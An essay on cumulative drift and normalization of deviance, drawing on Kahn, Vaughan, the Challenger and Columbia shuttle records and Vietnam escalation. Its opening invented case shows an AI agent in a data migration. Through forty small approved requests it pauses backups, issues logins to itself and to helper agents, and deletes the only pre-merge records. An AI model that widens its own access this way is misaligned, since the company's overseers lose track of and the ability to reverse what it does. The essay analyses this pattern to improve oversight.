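# Cumulative Drift Through Incremental Approvals and the Normalization of Deviance

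## How small approved changes add up to an unapproved outcome

Cumulative drift is how far a plan, system or policy has moved from its originally approved form through changes that people approved or tolerated one at a time. Each change can be small and reasonable even if nobody would have accepted the combined result. Drift happens in engineering, war, government and markets. It also matters for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by acting on computers and often stop to ask a person for permission.

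In an invented case, a company that rents out medical equipment gives an AI agent the job of moving its customer records from an old server to a new database. The operations manager approves a one-page plan that allows the agent only to read the old customer table and write to the new database. On the first afternoon, the agent finds that half the delivery addresses are in the billing system, so it asks to read billing entries, and later to correct them. Some customers appear twice, so it asks to merge records that match exactly, and a few days later to merge records that match apart from a typing error. A nightly backup keeps locking the tables, so the agent asks to pause the backup until Friday, and then until the job is done. Its login expires every twelve hours, which delays the work overnight, so in request 23 it asks to renew its own login, and in request 31 to create logins for two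 helper agents. Then the old server runs short of space, and in request 38 the agent asks to delete records it has already copied.

After forty requests, all granted, the agent can change billing data and issue logins to other programs. It has merged several thousand customer records, using its own judgment of what counts as a typing error, and has deleted the only copy of the records from before the merge. There has been no backup for three weeks. Three managers approved the requests, each time in under a minute and for a decent reason, and the agent did not deceive them. If it had asked for all forty things on the first morning, the operations manager would have said no.

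### The ingredients

The managers judged each request separately, weighing a small grant against a delay. The economist Alfred Kahn described this pattern in 1966 as "the tyranny of small decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells his example of the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The train ran in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, and people went by car, air or bus when they could. The railway closed the line in May 1959 for lack of revenue, which dismayed the same people. Kahn argued that a hundred consumers who each choose one way would not necessarily have voted for the combined result if asked about it directly. The comparison with the migration is loose, because the travelers were not approving anything and had no common superior, whereas someone at the company could have reviewed the grants together.

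The managers' baseline, the state against which they judged each change, also moved. The original baseline was the one-page plan, and the current baseline is the system with all the changes so far. Merging near matches looked like a small change because the agent was already merging exact matches. Compared with the one-page plan, it would have looked like a different job. Rebaselining means replacing the baseline with a newer one, so that past departures no longer count. An organization can do this openly, by reissuing the plan, or without noticing. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how the unnoticed kind takes hold. A first decision succeeds, or at least doesn't obviously fail, and becomes the precedent for the next. Newcomers who find the practice odd hear the reasoning behind it, learn that this is how things are done, and often go along.

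In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, the environmental scientist William Odum (1982) applied Kahn's idea to the coast of New England, where almost half the marshland of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970. No one planned this loss or kept track of the total. It resulted from hundreds of decisions about small tracts, and no one with the authority to decide for the whole coast was ever asked whether to keep the marshes. Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to preserve them. He had no survey to support that guess, but it is clear without one that nobody made a decision about the marshes as a whole.

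Adding a more senior reviewer does not guarantee that anyone sees the combined effect of the changes. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure, and its dependence on information from below, can hide the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight, even when no one conceals anything. In the migration, managers knew about the work only through the agent's short messages about its own next step.

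Meanwhile, the changes became harder to reverse. After request 5 the company could have undone everything in an hour, but after request 38 it could not undo the merging at all. Odum saw the same thing in the Florida Everglades, where people kept adding one more drainage canal, one more road, one more retirement village, one more well for Miami. By 1982 he was unsure how anyone could reverse the damage. Vaughan notes that people also become committed to their course once colleagues know about their decision and its good result, and contrary information is then less likely to change their minds.

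### Neighboring terms

Writers often use several other terms interchangeably for things of this kind. The terms differ in whether anyone intends the total change and whether anyone is breaking a standard. Cumulative drift is the broad term for the result, and it applies in all of these cases.

| Term | Meaning | Does anyone intend the total? | Is someone breaking a standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | An organization comes to treat departures from its own standard as acceptable and expected | No | Yes, though insiders stop seeing it that way |
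| Scope creep | A project's agreed content grows through successive additions | Usually not | Not necessarily; the client may have agreed to every addition |
| Mission creep | A military operation's aims or forces grow beyond those first authorized | Usually not | Depends on whether the authority that set the limits also widened them |
| Salami-slicing | Someone deliberately divides a large change into pieces small enough to escape refusal or review | Yes | Each piece may comply, while the division defeats the purpose of the rule |

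Normalization of deviance is Vaughan's term, from her study of the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, "normalized" means that engineers examined evidence that a part was not performing as predicted and reinterpreted it as acceptable and non-deviant. This is narrower than the common use of the term for any slackening of discipline. Each decision seemed correct and routine to the engineers at the time, and the series had what she calls a "cumulative directionality" only in retrospect. A journalist's gloss reprinted in University of Chicago Press' *The Normalization of Deviance* is that things once classed as "not okay" slowly become "okay", and that the insiders sincerely believed this. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan took up the case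 thinking it was typical misconduct, but changed her mind because of what she found in the archives.

Unlike the rest, salami-slicing involves someone who knows from the start where the small requests will lead. But it leaves the same record as someone who gets there without planning to, a list of small requests, each with a plausible reason. A reader could not tell from the forty entries in the migration log alone whether the agent knew on day one that it would want to issue its own logins or had run into one obstacle after another. A safeguard that looks for bad intent would therefore miss the unplanned version, which does the same damage to the records.

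### Staged execution

A staged execution regime seems at first as though it should prevent this drift. An AI system carries out an approved plan in bounded stages, with a check before it continues, and separate parts of the regime propose, evaluate and carry out the plan. Eric Drexler, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, set out a well-developed version called "open agency". Generative models produce many rival proposals, independent critics help people choose among them, and task-oriented agents then act in increments under a schedule and a budget. Other AI systems monitor the work to guide revisions to the plan. Drexler stresses that the division is between roles, and that very capable models could fill any or all of them.

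*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) makes a related proposal about the plan itself, which is to turn loosely stated human purposes into artifacts that people can inspect and that bind what the agent does. The paper contrasts closed worlds, where the problem largely comes with a way to check the result, with open ones, such as a working institution, where it does not. The migration is an open-world task because a program could check that every record had reached the new database, but not that the company still wanted the result.

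Bounded stages limit how much can go wrong in one step. But any workable process must let people revise the plan between stages, and these revisions can allow drift because each one is itself a small approved change.

### The start-to-end test

The test for drift is whether the people with authority to approve the changes would have approved the whole if they had been shown the start and the end together. A large change is not enough by itself. The closest precedent for this test is Kahn's remark about consumers who never got to vote on the large decision. The migration fails the test. Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020), a blog post on military procurement, applies much the same test to the F-35 fighter. It considers whether the Pentagon would have gone ahead if it had known in 2001 what state the program would later be in, and concludes "Probably not." This is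 one commentator's judgment, with no figures behind it. A "no" shows that nobody ever approved the total change and that someone with authority should now decide about it. They may still have good reason to continue, because the money already spent is gone and finishing may be better than stopping.

The test is harder to apply when a project changed because people learned something. Suppose a charity's trustees approve sixty deep wells for a dry district, but laboratory tests on the first six show too much fluoride for safe drinking. The team tries filters, which clog, then rainwater tanks, which work. Two years later the district has four hundred tanks, a repair workshop and no new wells. This project drifted further from its original baseline than the migration did, yet few people would call it a failure of approval. Trustees who see only the original plan and the outcome may well ask what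 happened to their wells, but they will very likely approve the outcome if they also see the fluoride results and the record of the filters.

So the approvers need to see the start, the end and what people learned on the way. This makes the test fairer but also easier to abuse, because anyone defending a drifted project will say that they learned something. The operations manager could say the company had learned it could do without backups during a migration, when all it knew was that no disk had failed in three weeks. A lesson that convinces only the people who took the previous steps is a poor reason for approval. The fluoride reports are stronger evidence because they could have come out the other way, and they would persuade someone who had not attended the earlier meetings.

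### Lindblom's case for small steps

Small steps can still be a good way to proceed. Their classic defense is Charles Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959). The editors' note to a later essay, *Incrementalism*, calls it the most cited, reprinted and downloaded article in the history of *Public Administration Review*. Lindblom imagined an official making policy on inflation. The official could list every value at stake, rank all possible outcomes, and compare every policy from full central control to a completely free market. Or the official could try to keep prices level, consider a few other goals, and set most of the rest aside. Lindblom called the thorough method the "root" and the modest one the "branch", or successive limited comparisons. According to the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, the root method requires settled values before the analysis begins, while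 officials using the branch method work out what they want and how to get it at the same time.

Lindblom thought the branch method, in which officials change policy in small steps, was safer as well as more practical, because nobody knows enough about society to avoid repeated errors in predicting what a policy will do. In the passage reprinted by Acquisition Talk, he gives four ways that small steps keep errors from becoming serious and lasting. Officials learn from past steps what similar steps are likely to do. They need not attempt great leaps that depend on predictions beyond anyone's knowledge. They can test their previous predictions with each new step, and they can often correct errors quickly.

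The migration also avoided any great leap, but it lacked most of what makes small steps safe. The managers learned little from past steps because nobody checked a sample of merged records before widening the rule for merging. Nobody had written down what they expected from pausing the backup, so there was no prediction to test. After request 38, mistakes could no longer be repaired quickly. The charity moved further from where it started, but it had nearly all of these safeguards. Drift differs from learning in that the approval of the last step, rather than its results, influences the next decision.

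Lindblom's argument also raises a serious objection to the start-to-end test. He held that what people want changes as they reconsider it. If so, it is hard to see why their original wishes should bind them. Under the test, approvers can still change their minds, as the trustees did, and accept something they would once have refused. The test requires only that they consider the total change when they do so.

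A more detailed initial plan is not an obvious cure either. Acquisition Talk criticizes the Pentagon for requiring fixed requirements, lifetime costs and support plans before full-scale development, as though the coming decades were knowable. It adds that once a program is approved, almost any change will pass if it looks like a technical or cost problem in carrying out the plan. If that is right, a heavily planned program can still drift. Small steps also have a drawback, since a bold trial may teach a government more than a cautious one when it can easily undo a policy that fails. Both points suggest that the size of a step matters less than whether people check the results and can still turn back.

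Evidence on how often and why small approvals add up to a bad outcome comes from accident investigations, histories of war, project data, experiments on people and measurements of AI agents. Some of this evidence conflicts. Formal arguments show how steps that are each sound can together produce a bad result. Engineering, law and statistics have used safeguards against this, and some have worked better than others.

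## The Challenger and Columbia investigations

The losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia are the best-documented cases of cumulative drift. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke up on its return from orbit in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Each accident killed seven people. NASA, the US space agency, had known about both faults for years and had repeatedly cleared shuttles to fly with them. Investigators could trace these clearances one by one because managers had to certify in writing before each launch that the shuttle was ready.

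### The O-ring record

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and a heat-resistant putty was supposed to shield them. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The original baseline was therefore no damage to the rings.

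The first sign of trouble came in a 1977 test, four years before the first shuttle launch. Engineers filled a booster case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a burning motor. The case held, but the two metal parts of the joint bent away from each other, although the design analysis had predicted that they would press together. Thiokol's supervisor of structures put the opening at up to 0.052 inches. This "joint rotation" loosened the squeeze on the rings just when they had to seal. Thiokol's engineers did not believe it would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests of it.

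Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. Leon Ray reported in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable and recommended a new joint. He then wrote two memos, in January 1978 and January 1979, which John Miller, head of the solid rocket motor branch, signed. The second described Thiokol's position as "completely unacceptable." The commission found no reply to either memo. Ray also visited two companies that made O-rings, and staff at one thought the ring had to do more than it was designed to do.

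NASA ranked shuttle parts by the consequences of failure. In November 1980 it listed the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that a total failure could destroy the shuttle but that there was a backup, the second ring. The same entry included a note that nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum operating pressure. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall removed the R, which made the joint a single point of failure. NASA's requirements did not allow that, so headquarters approved a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the sixth flight. Two officials told the commission that the purpose of the waiver was to let this flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this. Glynn Lunney, then the program's manager, testified that he had assumed there would still be two working seals most of the time.

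The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives these changes in the opposite order, with the joint rising to Criticality 1 and later dropping to 1R. The Rogers Commission's dates are safer to use because it quoted the lists themselves. The confusion may have arisen because people at Thiokol and Marshall kept writing 1R in their tracking documents long after the change to Criticality 1.

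### How the acceptable damage grew

Hot gas first damaged a ring in flight on the second mission, in November 1981, eroding it to a depth of 0.053 inches. Workers assembled the field joints at the launch site, and each joint had two rings, the first called the primary ring. No later flight eroded a primary ring in these joints more deeply, but damage to the joints became more common and took new forms, and reviewers accepted more of it.

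| Flight | What engineers found afterward | What reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary ring in a field joint | Did not discuss it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and in a nozzle joint | Accepted up to 0.090 inches of predicted erosion, since a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had sealed in a test |
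| January 1985 | Hot gas past the primary ring in two field joints, and the first heat damage to a backup ring | Accepted the risk, partly because there was a backup ring |
| April 1985 | 0.171 inches of erosion on a primary ring in a nozzle joint, which had never sealed, and 0.032 inches on its backup | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

At the hearings, Commissioner Robert Hotz told Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, that the criteria for flight had loosened as the observed erosion increased, to the point that the shuttle flew after a primary ring had failed to seal. Mulloy agreed but still defended the safety margin as wide. He said a ring had sealed in a test with 0.125 inches missing, while the worst erosion in a field joint was 0.053 inches. A member of the commission's staff reminded him that the readiness reviews had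 relied on 0.090 and 0.095, a margin of about 5 percent.

A safety check caused some of the growth in seal damage. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the rings to check for leaks. The putty could hide a bad seal at low pressure, so they raised the test pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The stronger blast made holes in the putty, and during launch these holes directed jets of hot gas at the rings. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints rose, the share of flights with damage there went from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent. Thiokol and NASA both knew about the connection and had reason to want a more reliable leak check, but nobody had ever approved a booster whose seals burned on most flights.

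The meaning of a launch constraint also changed. A 1980 letter from Marshall defined it as a problem that stayed open until someone had resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not happen on the coming flight. Mulloy described it to the commission as a duty to show at each review that the latest damage was within past experience and that the earlier analysis still held. Erosion on the last flight was a reason not to launch under the written definition, but Mulloy's version made it part of the experience that justified launching.

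In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the erosion problems, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. When the commission asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall recorded the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy testified that the closure was a mistake and that it kept the constraint from coming up as an open item for that flight.

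### The night before the launch

The January 1985 flight had been the coldest so far, with the rings at 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described the grease between the rings afterward as black as coal, which meant hot gas had passed the first seal. Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring sprang back as the metal moved away from it. The ring never lost contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had still not regained it when the testers stopped after ten minutes. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that the company had been wrong to accept flying "without fear of failure" while it looked for a solution. He warned that if the April damage happened again in a field joint, it could kill a crew.

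On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time the next morning. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy also objected, later telling the Rogers Commission that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until, as Boisjoly recalled, it was clear that nobody was listening. A senior manager, Jerry Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching.

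Lund had always had to convince Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly. He testified that he and his colleagues ended up trying that night to prove that the motor would fail, but couldn't.

They had stronger evidence than they realized. The managers had compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had launched at anything from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. Including the undamaged flights reveals one. Of the twenty flights launched at 66°F or warmer, three had heat damage in the field joints, and one could not be inspected because its boosters were lost at sea. All four flights launched at 63°F or colder had heat damage in those joints. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 inspected flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison, though it needed only a list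 of past flights.

### Vaughan's cycle

Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes the O-ring history as a cycle of five steps. A sign of danger appears, officials acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. When the next sign appears, reviewers compare it with what they accepted last time rather than with the original design.

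In testimony to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), Vaughan called the decisions that led to the Challenger launch "an incremental descent into poor judgment." By the night before the launch, the engineers had a long history of analyses that found no threat to the flight, and the decision to launch widened the bounds of acceptable risk once more.

A chart from February 1985 supports her claim about the moving comparison. After the cold January flight, Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a factor. By the top-level readiness review, the analysis had shrunk to one page, which did not mention temperature and cited the March 1984 review to justify accepting the risk. The damage from 1981 fits the cycle less well because nobody raised it at the next readiness review, so there was no official acceptance to serve as a precedent. The drift started with that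 omission, and the formal cycle began after the flight of February 1984.

Vaughan also explained why the people involved saw no trend. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one without. Some were weak, such as the cold in January 1985, which looked like a freak event. One engineer compared it to having a hundred-year storm two years in a row. Others had become routine, since seven of the nine flights in the year before the accident had eroded rings. NASA also had many other risks to watch, with 978 items on its Criticality 1 list at one time.

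The readiness reviews might have interrupted the cycle, but they tended to strengthen it. Engineers at the lowest level had to agree on a position before their project manager presented it to higher levels. Reviewers there challenged it and often asked for more analysis, but in Vaughan's account the new analysis tended to support the first recommendation, and the engineers' real doubts had disappeared by the time it reached the top level. A committee of the House of Representatives reached a similar view in 1986, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later recalled. The committee concluded that the reviews had worked as designed but could not be expected to stop a flight over a flaw that project managers had already accepted.

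### Foam

Foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank to keep ice from forming. The original requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris, apart from minor losses due to heating, and required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterward that they would have had a hard time clearing the shuttle to fly if they had known about the debris in advance, which was in effect a start-to-end test applied after a single flight.

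Over the next two decades NASA's managers came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance job between flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced this change through foam losses from the left bipod ramp, a thick wedge of foam near a strut that joined the orbiter to the tank. The first known loss there was in 1983. NASA declared it an In-Flight Anomaly, which meant someone had to resolve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly once technicians had repaired the orbiter's tiles, and their paperwork for the next flight did not mention correcting the foam loss. In 1992, after another loss, one NASA office called the damage an accepted risk while another decided it was not a safety issue.

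By 1993 managers were closing foam anomalies as "in family", NASA's label for a problem it had already seen, analyzed and understood. NASA had introduced the label after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention. The board pointed out that familiar problems therefore got less, even when they violated a requirement. After unusually heavy foam loss in 1997, engineers spent nine missions testing changes to another part of the tank. Managers then declared the shedding there acceptable, although according to the board the changes had only reduced it to earlier levels, which had never met the requirement.

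The orbiter Atlantis had already come close to disaster in December 1988, when debris from a booster knocked off a tile and left 707 marks. The missing tile happened to sit over a thick aluminum plate, and the commander later said the heat of re-entry might have burned through without the plate. The investigators recommended better records of tile damage and design changes to eliminate the sources of debris, but the board found the same weaknesses fourteen years later.

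In October 2002, shuttle program managers made the decision most directly connected to Columbia. During STS-112, a flight of Atlantis, a piece of the bipod ramp measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off and gouged the foam on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly. The managers declined and instead assigned the tank project an action to find the cause. It was the first time they had declined to declare an anomaly after a known loss from the ramp. The report was due in December, after the next scheduled launch. The managers later postponed it until after Columbia's flight, so two missions would fly before anyone had to explain the loss. Because program rules required discussion only of anomalies, the documents for Columbia's readiness review contain nothing about the loss.

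The case for flying relied on past success. The tank project's manager told reviewers that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, and that the chance of losing a ramp had not changed. NASA's safety office put the chance of no further ramp loss at 99 percent. It had rebaselined by counting only the flights since the last loss it knew of, which left out three earlier losses, and it had assumed that nothing came off on flights without usable pictures. The board estimated a loss on about one flight in ten.

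These managers were also under schedule pressure. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and headquarters had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Delaying flights over foam would have put that date at risk. The board thought that both the schedule and years of flying with foam loss appeared to have affected the decision about STS-112.

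Foam struck Columbia's wing on January 16, 2003. Engineers asked for in-orbit pictures of the damage, but managers had one request canceled and asked the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for another. Without the pictures, it was hard to show that the wing was damaged. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, repeatedly said that foam was a maintenance matter. As with Challenger, the people with doubts had to prove the danger, and the earlier approvals counted against them.

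Reviewers had also considered both problems one incident at a time. NASA analyzed the trend in foam losses so poorly that it missed two of the seven losses from the ramp until the board asked for a search of old film. It had a procedure for revising a hazard analysis when a design changed, but none for when an existing design repeatedly failed to perform as expected. The O-ring engineers wrote increasingly alarmed memos, but the board found no similar series of memos about foam. Reviewers who wait for someone to object would probably have missed the foam problem.

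### What 24 safe flights could show

The statistical strength of Mulloy's appeal to 24 earlier flights can be calculated. If every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, independently of the others, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^24. This equals 5 percent when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 0.117. At 95 percent confidence, the record before Challenger therefore ruled out only loss rates above about 12 percent per flight, or one flight in eight or nine.

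The true rate could have been much lower. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, put it on the order of 1 percent. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79 percent. At one loss in a hundred thousand flights, such a run is almost certain. Because a safe run is likely at either rate, it is weak evidence for one over the other. The 87 safe flights between the two accidents lowered the upper limit to about 3.4 percent. Counting Columbia's last flight, the shuttle had flown 113 times and two orbiters had been lost, a rate of 1.8 percent.

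The upper limit on the loss rate is higher when only flights similar to Challenger's are counted. Only seven earlier flights had heat damage in the field joints, and seven safe returns are compatible with a loss rate of up to 35 percent among such flights. No earlier flight had launched with O-rings anywhere near 31°F, the temperature the commission listed for Challenger, so there were no flights from which to estimate the risk at that temperature.

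Feynman compared the decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette," in which each safe flight became a reason to lower the standard a little. The Columbia board objected that the comparison is possible only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill. The objection is fair about what people at NASA believed, but Feynman's criticism of their reasoning still holds, since 24 safe flights were weak evidence of safety even before Challenger launched.

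### Managers, rules and dissenters

The Rogers Commission put much of the responsibility on management. It found that NASA had minimized the joint problems in briefings, and that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the recent erosion or the engineers' continued opposition. The commission thought they would very probably not have launched if they had known. In Vaughan's account, by contrast, people followed the rules and still reached a disastrous result. In a passage that appears in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she argues that the commissioners mistook waivers, a formal NASA procedure, for recklessly setting requirements aside. She told Columbia Magazine that they had not understood the language NASA's managers used.

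Vaughan argues convincingly that the waivers followed procedure, but the record does not show that managers followed the rules throughout. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and officials at that level apparently never learned of the O-ring constraint. Mulloy also understood "constraint" much more loosely than the written rules defined it. He may have been sincere, but the commission had good reason to object.

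The two accounts are more compatible than this dispute suggests. Vaughan's cycle explains why the people who worked on the boosters kept approving flights, while the commission's findings about communication explain why people elsewhere in NASA, who might have been shocked, did not step in. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told the commission that he would have insisted on starting a design change right away if he had known in 1982 that the joint lacked a reliable backup. By his account, he did not know about this weakness, which made erosion so dangerous.

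Boisjoly's memo of July 1985 and Ray's objections from the 1970s are evidence against any claim that insiders could no longer see the danger. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, also thought the company should stop shipping motors, though he admitted telling "not the right people." But Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying under normal circumstances, by which he meant conditions within past experience. He tried to stop the launch on the last night because the cold was outside that experience. Even the best-known dissenter had partly accepted the moving baseline, which is perhaps the best single piece of evidence for Vaughan's theory.

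According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, the leading explanation before her book appeared was groupthink, the tendency of a close group to suppress its own doubts. The conference call only partly fits that explanation. Engineers argued openly for hours, but nobody spoke up when a Marshall manager asked for final comments. Groupthink also does little to explain the preceding years, when most of the drift took place.

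### Hindsight and the missing cases

Both inquiries began with a disaster and worked backward. Someone who knows that a joint failed will search for memos about joints, and the warnings in them will seem clearer than they did at the time, among hundreds of other problems. Vaughan described this problem in her testimony, and the Columbia board tried to reconstruct what people knew at each launch. Such efforts reduce hindsight bias but cannot remove it, because the investigators chose which part of the shuttle to study based on the accident.

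The board corrected a related error of its own after checking which flights had pictures. Five of the seven known losses from the ramp had happened on Columbia, and the board first took this for a trend that NASA had been negligent to miss. Columbia probably had more known losses because it had more pictures. It had usable pictures of the ramp for 26 of its 28 flights, while Discovery, another orbiter, had them for only 14 of 30.

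This problem also affects the theory itself, on a larger scale. The Criticality 1 list had 978 parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and NASA recorded why it considered each risk acceptable. Nobody knows how many of these parts went through a cycle like that of the O-rings and never caused harm. If there were hundreds, the cycle would be a poor predictor of disaster, however well it describes the two that happened. NASA also sometimes stopped in time, suspending launches, in some cases for months, over obvious dangers from faulty wiring and cracked metal parts.

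Columbia does not independently confirm what Vaughan found in Challenger, because the same agency was flying the space shuttle in both cases and the Columbia board used her concept in its analysis after hearing her testify. Vaughan herself cautioned the board that she had spent nine years on her Challenger book and had done no comparable work on Columbia. The two inquiries give strong evidence that small approvals can add up in this way, and good evidence of how it happened at NASA. They cannot show how often this happens, because that would take a list of accepted anomalies drawn up before anyone knew which ones would matter.

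## Military interventions that widened step by step

Governments have also widened wars through a series of separate approvals. Vietnam is the standard example, although some historians deny that it was drift. NASA's senior officials missed much of the evidence about the O-rings, but warnings about Vietnam reached the president, who approved the next step anyway. Historians use the memos and tape recordings from his White House to debate why.

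### Vietnam, 1960 to 1968

The United States sent troops to help South Vietnam's government fight the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency that North Vietnam supported. The table gives the Defense Department's year-end troop counts, rounded.

| Year | US troops in South Vietnam | Main decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 900 | President Eisenhower keeps a small mission of military advisers |
| 1961 | 3,200 | President Kennedy declines to send combat units but approves more advisers and helicopter crews |
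| 1962 | 11,300 | The advisers and support units arrive, under a new military command |
| 1963 | 16,300 | Washington signals that it will not oppose a coup against South Vietnam's president |
| 1964 | 23,300 | Congress passes the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, which supports "all necessary" steps |
| 1965 | 184,300 | President Johnson bombs the North, lands Marines and, in July, commits to a large ground war |
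| 1966 | 385,300 | Johnson approves a ceiling of 470,000 |
| 1967 | 485,600 | Commanders ask for up to 200,000 more, and Johnson raises the ceiling to 525,000 |
| 1968 | 536,100 | Commanders ask for another 206,000, and Johnson sends a small fraction |

The United States disguised some of its early steps in Vietnam. The Geneva accords of 1954 restricted new foreign military personnel, so it sent an "Equipment Recovery Mission", which roughly doubled the number of American advisers. *Pentagon Papers Part IV B 3*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, calls the mission a thinly veiled device for adding Americans.

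The steps came fastest in 1965. On February 7 the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the attack led Johnson to authorize the bombing of the North. The bombers' airfields then needed guards, and on March 8 about 3,500 Marines landed at Da Nang to protect the base there. Within a month Johnson had allowed them to go on the offensive. The memorandum recording that decision included a request that officials avoid publicity and present the changes as "gradual and wholly consistent with existing policy."

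### The quagmire and the stalemate machine

The classic account of Vietnam as drift is *The Bitter Heritage* (1967) by Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a historian who had worked in Kennedy's White House. Schlesinger wrote that officials had reasonably regarded each step as the last one needed, but "each step led only to the next" (quoted on Wikipedia), until the country was in a land war in Asia that no president had wanted. He called it a tragedy without villains. A Kirkus review from the time highlighted his criticism of the military for always proposing "one more step".

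Daniel Ellsberg, the defense analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, rejected this view in an essay called "The Quagmire Myth and the Stalemate Machine", which he later summarized in *Papers on the War* (1972). Ellsberg thought two rules could reproduce the presidents' decisions. The first, which took priority, was not to lose South Vietnam to the communists before the next election. The second was to avoid drastic measures, such as sending combat troops or calling up the reserves, unless the current crisis made them necessary under the first rule. A president who follows both rules will do just enough to postpone defeat. When the situation gets worse again, the same rules lead to a larger step, so the war keeps growing even though nobody expects to win it.

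Schlesinger and Ellsberg disagreed about whether presidents were hopeful when they escalated. Schlesinger's account implies that they were, since they thought one more step would be enough. Ellsberg argued that significant escalations had come only in crises, when failure was impending, and he limited his model to those moments.

Ellsberg's later note *The Desperate Proposal Pattern*, posted in 2024, explains the reasoning with a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. If a leader scores defeat as 0 and anything that counts as victory as 1, and ignores the lives and money lost, an option's expected score is its probability of success. A plan with a 10 percent chance of success scores 0.1 and withdrawal scores 0, so the leader prefers the plan even if it is likely to end in a much bloodier defeat.

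*The Irony of Vietnam* (Gelb and Betts, 1979) reached a conclusion similar to Ellsberg's. Leslie Gelb, who had directed the team that wrote the Pentagon Papers, and Richard Betts argued that the decision-making system worked even though the policy failed, because the system kept producing the commitment that six administrations thought necessary. According to Brookings' summary of the book, the presidents knew the risks and had no illusions about the outcome. Ellsberg emphasized elections, while Gelb and Betts put more weight on a shared belief that the country must not lose Vietnam.

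### The decision of July 1965

In June 1965 General William Westmoreland, the American commander, reported that South Vietnam's army was close to breaking and asked for reinforcements that would bring the allied force to 44 battalions. On July 20 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told Johnson that he could withdraw, hold on with about 75,000 troops, or expand to about 175,000. McNamara recommended expanding and warned that another 100,000 troops might be needed in 1966.

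George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued for cutting losses. In a memo of July 1 he wrote that nobody could assure the president of victory, however many hundred thousand troops he sent. Ball thought that once the United States had suffered large casualties, it would be unable to stop without humiliation, and that humiliation was the more likely result, even after terrible losses. He made the case again to Johnson and his advisers on July 21. Johnson worried that withdrawal would make America look like a paper tiger. The next day the commandant of the Marine Corps told the president that the job would take five years and 500,000 troops. The United States had 485,600 troops in Vietnam at the end of 1967.

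Johnson had told McNamara in a recorded phone call in June that he did not believe the enemy would ever quit. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he thought the July step would be the last one needed. The July step fits Ellsberg's model well, including the fact that a crisis prompted it.

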